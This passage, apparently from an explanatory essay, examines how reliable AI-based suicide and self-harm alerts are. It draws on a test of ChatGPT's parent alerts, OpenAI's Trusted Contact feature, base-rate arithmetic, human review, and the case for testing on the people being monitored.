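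Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) shows that alerts were rare in conversations designed to produce them. The two alerts can't be divided by the 450 prompts to get recall, because a prompt is a single message and one alert could cover a whole conversation.

OpenAI replied that the tests did not accurately reflect how the system works, because alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account and most of the tests had probably ended before then. The institute answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none produced a timely alert, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links an account during a crisis might get no alerts for the first few hours, when they may matter most.

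Only accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics produced alerts. The institute suspects that alerts depend on this history rather than on how serious a message is. Such a design would prevent a single joke from alarming a parent, but it would delay the response to a sudden crisis. Teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). An hour-long test therefore contains more conversation than the average teenager has in four days.

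The institute also found that ChatGPT failed to refer users to crisis support in more than one in four cases where it should have. This failure is separate from the missing alerts, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline without telling a parent. The institute's summary gives no rate of false alerts, so it doesn't show how many harmless conversations would trigger one if OpenAI lowered the threshold. The institute receives some of its funding from makers of products it tests, but says it has full editorial independence.

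OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults choose a friend or relative for ChatGPT to notify. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to reach out to them. Trained reviewers then examine the case, and OpenAI aims to complete this within an hour. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short message that mentions self-harm but includes nothing from the conversation.

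OpenAI acknowledges that a notification "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing", but the announcement gives no figures for false alerts or missed cases. The feature also helps only people who have set it up and whose contact has accepted the invitation. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) points out that someone already in crisis may find these steps difficult.

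NPR estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million of ChatGPT's billion-plus weekly users, or roughly one in a thousand, discuss suicide or self-harm with it each week. At that rate, a program with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would be right in only 1.6% of its alerts. For half of the alerts to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.08% of the other users. This may be achievable for explicit statements about suicide, which are much easier to detect than distress in general. It would be far harder for people who only hint at suicidal thoughts.

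### Human review

Human review can make alerts much more reliable. Suppose reviewers read all 5,750 alerts in the original example, dismiss 80% of the false ones and wrongly dismiss 10% of the true ones. That leaves 720 true alerts and 990 false ones, so about 42% are right instead of 14%. The number of people missed rises from 200 to 280, because reviewers dismiss 80 true alerts and never see the 200 people the program failed to flag. At five minutes an alert, the work would take about 480 hours.

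The assumed 80% and 10% may be too optimistic. Readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm in *iSarcasm*, and reviewers who see only a post have no more information than those readers had. Facebook's reviewers could also consider friends' comments. A reviewer of a chatbot conversation may have much more information than a single post provides, if the user has said more.

Review protects people only if it happens before the alert has consequences. At Facebook and OpenAI, trained reviewers see an alert before the authorities or the trusted contact do, whereas Radar emailed subscribers directly. In Lawrence, officials recognised that the photographs were harmless only after the students had been to the principal's office. In Tennessee, people were involved throughout and still treated a joke as a crime. Reviewers also need to know the context of a message and be free to take no action.

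### Abstaining, and asking the person

A classifier could also abstain, giving no answer when a post is ambiguous. This is useful only if someone follows up on those posts. Otherwise, abstaining has the same effect as a higher threshold and misses more people.

One option is to match the response to the program's confidence. Facebook did something similar in 2017, according to the World Economic Forum. For less urgent cases, it planned to prompt friends to contact the person and to offer those friends a message to start the conversation. Reviewers could contact people who seemed to be at high risk. A mistaken message from a friend does less harm than a mistaken visit from the police, so the threshold for prompting a friend can be lower. But even a gentle message can reveal more than the author wanted, as the objections to Radar showed.

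Asking the person directly can settle some cases that rereading the post cannot. Someone who was joking about homework can say so, and someone who wrote that they were just tired may be relieved that anybody asked. Radar instead asked a follower whether the post worried them. Trusted Contact at least tells users before telling anyone else, which gives them a chance to seek help themselves, but OpenAI does not describe any way for them to correct a misunderstanding at that point.

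Asking works less well for people determined to hide their distress, since some deny suicidal thoughts even to a doctor. They may be especially likely to deny them if they know that an honest answer could lead to a call to a parent or the police. It would therefore be wrong to treat a "no" as proof that the person is safe, or to assume that every denial is masking.

### Testing on the people concerned

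Developers should test a program on the people it will monitor, because rates of joking and masking differ between groups. Samaritans spent a year developing Radar with help from academic linguists and tested it on many people, but most or all of them had some connection with the project, and many were keen for it to succeed. The Twitter users with mental health problems who objected after the launch could have raised the same concerns during testing. Samaritans concluded that it should have consulted more widely.

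Language is another reason for local tests. More than 90% of the studies that Cao and colleagues reviewed used English. Facebook applied what its models had learned from languages with many examples to posts in languages with few. This extends the service to more people, but a joke common in one language may have no equivalent in another, so error rates need to be measured separately for each language.

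Local testing also helps reveal errors in severity ratings. Aquilina and colleagues argue that poorly calibrated models may harm some communities more than others. When their prompts gave models a community's identity and context, the models overrated distress less often but sometimes began to underrate it. A test that counted only false alarms would have recorded this change as an improvement.

Missed cases are much harder to count than false alarms. A school can check every alert, but to find the people its software missed, it would have to contact people who never triggered one. In the original example, 94,250 people receive no alert, and 200 of them are in distress. If the school interviewed 1,000 of them at random, it could expect to find only about two people in distress, even if everyone answered honestly. A sensitivity estimate based on so few cases would be too imprecise to be of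 much use.

Testers can avoid this problem by inventing users in distress, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did, but invented users reveal whatever the testers script. It would be better to recruit people who are already receiving care and agree to share their earlier posts and conversations. Researchers could then run the program on that material to see whom it would have flagged, though the test would still exclude people who never sought help.
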